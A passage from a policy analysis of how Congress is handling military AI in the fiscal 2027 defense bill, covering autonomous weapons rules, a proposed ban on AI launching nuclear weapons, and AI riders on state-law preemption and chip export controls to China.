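On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gives Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and reliable, controllable systems. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is a looser requirement than having a person approve its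 attacks. The memo does not use the phrase "human judgment".

Two other parts of the memo look like a response to Anthropic. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block the use of an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memo's policies, unless they grant a temporary waiver.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worried about the speed of the revision. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or restricted commanders' ability to use their judgment. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for a modest update because people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

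The 90 days ended on 3 September. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, so it is unclear whether Hegseth issued one or, if he did, what it changed. Members of the defense committees may know more, since section 251 entitles them to notice of any change within 30 days.

### The House and Senate texts for 2027

Section 1513 of the House bill began in the CITI print, part of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It would give the Pentagon a year to update the directive and related policies. Most importantly, the new policies would have to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including systems for planning operations, developing targets and matching munitions to them. Maven would almost certainly qualify. Clark called this a "big change".

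The House text is much less demanding about what the policies should contain. The May print lists eight subjects for the Pentagon to address and lets it decide the policy on each. Rules on overriding a system must be "realistic and combat-effective", and rules on approval must be "operationally responsive". The Pentagon would also need procedures for fielding systems rapidly after material changes to their software or data. Those procedures could be compatible with the directive's requirement for new tests only if the tests are quick.

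The committee's version later gained a stronger provision, which Basumallik and colleagues quote. It would require the Pentagon to "preserve existing human command responsibility for the use of force" and to identify who authorizes, supervises and terminates it, so someone would be answerable for each attack. But that person wouldn't have to check the machine's choice of target, and the word "existing" suggests the drafters wanted to keep current practice rather than tighten it.

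The Senate Armed Services Committee went further, with text that largely follows a bill Jack Reed and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced on 8 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Republican majority accepted that bill's language into the draft, along with substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee approved the whole defense bill 18-9. Kelly voted against it, citing its cost and Trump's decision to go to war with Iran in defiance of Congress.

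The two proposals compare with the directive as follows. The House column combines the May print with the later wording on command responsibility.

| Subject | Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | House section 1513 | Senate committee text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | The same weapons, plus AI that plans operations or recommends targets | Autonomous weapons and military AI |
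| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Existing command responsibility, with named people answerable | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Stopping an attack | The weapon stops or asks an operator if it can't stay within its limits | Pentagon writes the rules on intervention and override | Human supervision, a means of termination and fail-safes for manual control |
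| Records | AI must follow the Pentagon's ethical principles | Pentagon writes the rules on audits and tracing decisions | Records of targeting data and logic |
| Testing | Realistic tests, repeated after changes | Tests in proportion to risk | Testing criteria in law |
| Senior approval | Two-stage review | Pentagon sets rules for each category of system | Existing review process in law |
| Exceptions | Deputy secretary's waiver | Pentagon writes safeguards for temporary or conditional use | Waiver not directly addressed |

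The main strength of the Senate's requirements is that they are more specific. An inspector can check whether a drone logs why it chose a target, but would struggle to determine whether human judgment was "appropriate". The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" is also somewhat vague. Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, defines it as an "ability of a human", which concerns what a person could do rather than what they must do before each attack.

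O'Shaughnessy and Oyer overstate the effect of Kelly's provision when they write that it would block the removal of humans from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The Senate text keeps the directive's flexible standard, which the commander who launched the drone at sea would probably meet. The committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

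The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds, would enforce the testing rules. Basumallik and colleagues also find it unclear whether the current waiver would survive, because the Senate text sets firmer standards without mentioning it. A court or a future deputy secretary could read that omission as either keeping the waiver or ending it.

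Some members wanted simpler rules. Tokuda's *Amendment to H.R. 8800* proposed letting service members operate a weapon only with "human approval of the decision to operate" it. Approval to launch an autonomous drone might satisfy this requirement, and the secretary could waive it, although it sounds stricter than either bill. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a separate bipartisan bill in July to put human oversight into law.

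House section 1513 would better protect against a repeat of the school strike because it explicitly covers planning tools, while the Senate's requirements would do more to constrain the weapons themselves. Negotiators could still combine the two. If the bills lapse, Reed can reintroduce his framework next year as the Senate committee's leader.

### Nuclear launch

Congress has considered a separate and much simpler rule for nuclear launch. In 2023 three Democrats (Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer) and one Republican (Representative Ken Buck) introduced a bill to prevent AI from launching nuclear weapons. Congress did not enact it.

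The fiscal 2025 act includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that humans must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is a commitment rather than a prohibition, and it would be difficult to enforce against an administration that abandoned the policy.

Executive policy has offered firmer language, but a president can undo it without a vote in Congress. An October 2024 Biden White House framework barred agencies from removing the human from steps critical to a president's nuclear decisions. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum behind that framework, together with its "associated guidance". This appears to have ended the prohibition, although NSPM-11 also calls for a classified annex, which could contain a replacement. The rescission does not mean that the Trump administration plans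 to automate nuclear launch.

*AI Guardrails Act* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, describes a March bill that would bar AI from launching or detonating nuclear weapons. The Senate committee then put a similar ban in its 2027 defense bill, covering any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association describes this ban as categorical. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the bill forbids using AI for other lethal force only "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

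The ban does not cover the use of AI in nuclear targeting. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had proposed to prohibit that in a bill introduced on 2 June, but the committee did not adopt the proposal. A president might have only minutes to decide whether to launch, and if an AI system had assembled the target list and the options, the president could make the final decision while relying almost entirely on its work. A complete ban on AI in targeting would also have drawbacks, since software might catch human mistakes or help planners avoid cities. But a rule limited to launch does little to govern the preparation for it.

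### Whether to write the rules into law

The main argument for legislation is that the department can change or waive its own directive. Trump's memo gave Hegseth three months to revise it, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review for an urgent need that the department identifies. A statute would require the department to persuade Congress before lowering the standard.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that autonomy is most useful when decisions must be fast or the enemy has cut communications. In those same conditions, it says, AI models are most fragile, operators are most inclined to trust them, and no human is in a position to step in. The group therefore wants Congress to set a minimum human role in decisions to kill. In April a coalition of faith leaders asked for "meaningful human control". On 22 October the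 Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to add safeguards to the 2027 act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

But the same example shows why a minimum is hard to write. An operator can't supervise or recall a drone while the enemy is jamming its radio. A strict reading of the Senate text could rule out the drone when the military most wants to use it. A lenient reading might accept a timer that ends the mission automatically, which would limit the damage without giving anyone control over the attack. If Congress doesn't choose between these readings, the Pentagon will.

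Rigid rules can also become outdated. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in mission planning "begs for legislative oversight", but he worried that Congress might not loosen restrictions quickly enough as the technology improved. Vague rules avoid that problem but may protect only the appearance of control. An officer who approves hundreds of recommendations a day satisfies a requirement for human approval, but may have no time to question any of them.

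There are also constitutional objections. Brookings' *Regulating the use of artificial intelligence (AI) on the battlefield* reports the view of Ashley Deeks, a law professor, that Congress usually regulates national security when a practice could endanger Americans or the country's international standing, or when Congress wants to see what the military is doing. The reporting requirements of 2023 to 2025 easily fit the second case. Rules on how commanders use weapons in war are more likely to raise questions about the president's powers.

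Waivers are the usual compromise, but critics doubt that they restrain much. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told Responsible Statecraft that a high-risk system should require a vote of Congress, rather than the president being able to waive a ban and report it afterward. That would give Congress real control, though it could be slow in an emergency. Other critics in the same article asked what the penalties would be for breaking the rules, and conceded that a determined Pentagon would find a way around Congress.

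Basumallik and colleagues suggest a sunset clause, under which detailed rules would expire after one or two years unless Congress renewed them. This is a good way to address outdated rules, and the annual defense bill provides a regular chance to renew them. But it also favors opponents of the rules, because negotiators could let the protection lapse by dropping the renewal in private. It would make more sense to let the testing criteria and technical requirements expire while keeping the nuclear launch ban and the duty to keep records permanent. Better AI might justify a different test, but people would still need to know why a weapon chose its target.

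## Using the defense bill for AI law outside the Pentagon

Members of Congress also use the NDAA to pass AI laws that have little to do with running the armed forces. They attach these laws as riders, which are measures added to a bill on a different subject because that bill is likely to pass. Congress has used riders to give the government its legal authority to control AI chip exports and to organize civilian AI research. In late 2025, two contested riders failed, one to override state AI laws and one to restrict chip sales. A year later, three new chip bills were close to being included in the fiscal 2027 act.

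### Why AI bills end up in the NDAA

The argument for riders is that Congress passes the NDAA every year but rarely passes AI bills on their own, so a member who wants an AI law should try to attach it to the NDAA.

Basumallik and colleagues call the NDAA one of the few "must-pass" bills and give precedents from outside AI for attaching other policies to it. The Nunn-Lugar program, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle nuclear weapons, began as a proposed NDAA amendment. The fiscal 2019 act effectively barred the government from using equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

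The second premise is mostly true. By September 2026 members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). That month *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a Senate safety bill as the most likely route to action that year, but reported that the negotiators were still divided over how far to go. One exception is the Take It Down Act, which passed on its own in 2025 with almost no opposition. The act criminalized publishing intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent.

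A rider on the defense bill may still fail, because the bill has to pass and its managers have reason to keep out anything that might lose votes. Three groups can usually stop a rider. Party leaders control what reaches the floor. The chairs and ranking members of the two armed services committees negotiate the final text. By custom, they also seek the consent of the chairs whose committees have jurisdiction over the rider's subject. The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee have jurisdiction over export controls, while House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce cover most commercial uses of AI.

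A 2025 housing bill shows how hard it can be to pass non-defense legislation through the NDAA. The bill had multiple hearings and cleared committee 24-0, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2025). The Senate then approved it 77-20 as part of its fiscal 2026 NDAA, the committee's *ICYMI* reports. Negotiators left it out of the final act after House Republicans objected.

### What Congress has enacted this way

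The fiscal 2019 act contained two major laws on trade and investment. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) gave the Commerce Department permanent authority over exports of commercial goods that also have military uses. The previous statute had expired, and presidents had maintained the controls under emergency powers. ECRA also requires the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and control their export. A company usually needs a license to ship a controlled item to certain countries, and the department can refuse to grant one.

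Commerce listed AI as a candidate for these controls in November 2018, but it has used the emerging-technology process sparingly. ECRA's general authority has mattered much more, as the legal basis for the controls on advanced AI chips that Commerce introduced in October 2022 and has revised several times.

The second law, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), widened the powers of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies that reviews deals for security risks. The committee could previously review only deals that gave a foreigner control of an American business. FIRRMA added some minority investments in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Any technology controlled under ECRA's emerging-technology process automatically counts as critical, so a decision to restrict a technology's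 export can also expose foreign investments in it to review. The committee has since examined a minority investment by G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, in the American chip designer Cerebras. The review held up Cerebras's plans to list its shares until the committee cleared the deal in March 2025.

The fiscal 2020 act dealt with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. It required the director of national intelligence to report on how foreign governments could use them and to notify Congress of foreign deepfake campaigns aimed at American elections. It also authorized up to $5 million in prizes for technology to detect deepfakes, but it created no rules for people who make or distribute them. These provisions have since served mainly as a template for later acts. Congress ordered similar reports from the Department of Homeland Security in the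 fiscal 2021 act and another prize competition, run by the Pentagon, in the fiscal 2024 act.

The fiscal 2021 defense authorization act included the National AI Initiative Act. The initiative act created a White House office to coordinate AI research across civilian agencies and authorized the National Science Foundation to fund a network of research institutes. It also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST published the framework in January 2023, and many companies and agencies now use it as a reference. The foundation has funded more than two dozen institutes, although it announced the first months before the act passed.

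The same defense act authorized subsidies for semiconductor factories. Like weapons programs, they needed separate funding, which Congress did not provide until August 2022.

All of these riders concerned foreign threats or government research. None regulated how private companies develop AI models or stopped states from doing so, so preemption was a more ambitious use of the bill.

### The attempt to override state AI laws

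Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. States had passed laws on issues such as AI in hiring and election deepfakes, and technology companies complained that they would have to follow many different rules. In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill. The Senate voted 99-1 in July to remove it.

Supporters of preempting state AI laws turned to the fiscal 2026 NDAA that November. Republicans were "again shopping language" to colleagues, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise led the effort. President Trump publicly urged Congress to put a single federal standard in the defense bill or pass it separately.

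The proposal drew objections from Democrats, a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general, and prominent Republicans, including Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida. Their main complaint was that it would remove state protections, especially for children, before Congress had replaced them with anything comparable. In early December Scalise conceded that the NDAA was not the best place for the proposal.

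The attempt to preempt state AI laws seems to have failed mainly for lack of votes. Ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes, so a defense bill normally needs some Democratic support, and preemption also divided Republicans. Insisting on it could have delayed or defeated the whole act.

On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a legislative proposal, since a president can't cancel a state law by executive order.

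In 2026 supporters of preempting state AI laws mostly tried routes other than the defense bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House was also negotiating to trade preemption for federal online safety laws, including age verification. Free speech groups objected to the trade.

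Preemption does not appear to have returned to the defense bill. By early December 2026, the known AI riders in the negotiations concerned chips. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also sought a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies and had secured it in the bill at one point earlier in the year. Such an exemption could let competitors coordinate on safety without fear of being sued for collusion, but it could also protect agreements that mainly benefit the companies.

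### The GAIN AI Act

The second failure of 2025 was the GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks. It would have required sellers of advanced AI chips to meet American demand before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate passed it in October as part of its version of the NDAA.

Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, lobbied against the measure with White House support, and negotiators removed it. Within days, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips but much better than the chips Nvidia had previously been allowed to sell there.

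Riders on China could still pass with the right support. Fox Business' *Scott pushes 'aggressive posture against China'* lists investment restrictions among the fiscal 2026 measures promoted by Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. GAIN AI had majority support in the Senate, but the people negotiating the final text did not agree to it.

### The chip bills of 2026

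Banks returned with the AI Overwatch Act. In July 2026, WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) carried the announcement that he had "secured" its inclusion in the fiscal 2027 bill. The announcement was premature, because the full Senate still had to vote. Senate Armed Services Chairman Roger Wicker had agreed to put chip legislation in a managers' amendment, a package of changes that a bill's leaders offer together. By late September the defense bill was stuck until after the elections, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

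Three bills were in play, aimed at different ways for China to obtain computing power. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, gives the main terms of the December versions:

- The **AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of chips as advanced as Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would get 30 days to block licenses for sales of other advanced chips. The bill would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centers.
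- The **Chip Security Act** would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Exporters would have to report chips that had gone astray or been tampered with.
- The **MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make chips. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their controls with America's, after which the United States would apply its own rules to their companies.

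The remote-access provision matters because a company that can't buy a chip may be able to rent one. Commerce issued a rule on this in November, but a later administration could repeal it more easily than a statute. If the 30-day review works like the existing procedure for arms sales, Congress would have to pass a resolution that the president can veto, so blocking a license would usually take two-thirds of both chambers.

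Industry groups fought the tracking bill hardest in public. In a September letter quoted by Roll Call, groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, argued that it would reinforce a perception that American products "cannot be trusted". They also argued that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. The second objection weakened on 30 November, when Nvidia said it would require certain foreign cloud companies to run software that can track its processors. Even if the technology works, foreign customers might still distrust a chip that reports its location to the US government.

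Nvidia and AMD also lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Nvidia has said that the Chinese military has not bought its chips and that its licensed H200 sales drew little interest. Those sales made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the second quarter. Nvidia later stopped selling the H200 in China but still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. A Blackwell ban would cost Nvidia little at first, since it can't sell those chips in China now. The larger loss would be the chance to persuade Trump to change his mind.

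Beijing objected as soon as the plan became public. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesperson, warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. The Dutch government opposed the MATCH Act on behalf of ASML, whose machines print the circuits on chips. ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China.

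Then a scandal weakened Nvidia's position. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. According to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), she had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner suspected of helping China obtain restricted chips. Beijing denies that she is a spy. Speaker Mike Johnson described "a developing consensus" in Congress for limiting China's access to chips. Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang 11 days after he resigned, but lawmakers kept pressing for the bills.

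Scott was the last obstacle among the committee chairs. On 3 December he signaled his support for the first time, according to Politico reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills and needed only Scott's approval, according to *Congress moves toward tighter curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. The article cites unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the bills had changed only slightly.

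At least one change was useful to industry. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the revised version would require them to get American permission. These machines need regular maintenance, so a generous licensing policy could keep them running for years.

As of 4 December, the agreed text was not public and neither chamber had voted on it. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits, said there was as much as a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. Scott's approval probably improves those odds.

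Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin chips from China, so the central ban would make his stated policy law. But his administration allows H200 sales case by case, he helped restore Huang to his job, and the bills would reduce his freedom to bargain with Xi Jinping over chips. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign "almost anything" in the defense bill because he wants more defense spending and money for the war with Iran.

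That prediction is a little too confident. Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 bill, which contained the National AI Initiative Act, partly because Congress would not add a provision he wanted repealing online platforms' protection from lawsuits over users' posts. Congress overrode the veto only two days before its term ended, and a veto this December could leave as little time. Still, Trump would have to reject a defense bill to stop a chip ban he mostly says he wants, which gives the ban's supporters a stronger position than they had in 2025.

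### Whether riders are a good way to make AI law

Critics object that riders can pass without hearings and let a few leaders settle important policy in private. Members then have to accept or reject the whole defense bill, often within days of seeing the text. A representative who supports the military pay raise but opposes chip tracking can't vote for one without the other. Oversight is also a problem after enactment. The armed services committees question Pentagon officials every year, but the Commerce Department handles export controls, so other committees have to check whether the rider works.

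People who object to attaching riders to the defense bill often dislike the policies in those riders. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman from Kansas, called for a defense bill that would not harm the AI chip industry. Disliking a policy doesn't make the procedural objection wrong, but it helps explain why few people raise that objection to riders they support.

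Many riders have already had a public debate, which is the usual defense of the practice. The House passed FIRRMA 400-2 as a separate bill in June 2018 before it went into the defense act. The same is largely true of the Chip Security Act, since the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42-0 in March 2026. But earlier debate is less reassuring when the text changes afterward. The softer rules on servicing chipmaking machines came out of private negotiations, and the public learned about them from anonymous sources.

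The critics' objection is persuasive for preemption, which had a much weaker case for inclusion in the defense bill. Congress had debated the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and the Senate had just rejected it almost unanimously. Supporters wanted to use the defense bill to revive the idea without first settling what federal rules would replace the state laws.

The Take It Down Act became law as a standalone bill, so supporters overstate the case when they also say that riders are the only route open. Still, a strict ban on riders would probably have left the country without several of its most useful AI laws. A better rule would be to accept a rider only after a committee with relevant expertise has held a hearing and voted on it, and to publish the final text at least a week before the floor vote. Even this rule would not have kept GAIN AI in the bill, because negotiators can also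 remove a measure in private without explaining why.
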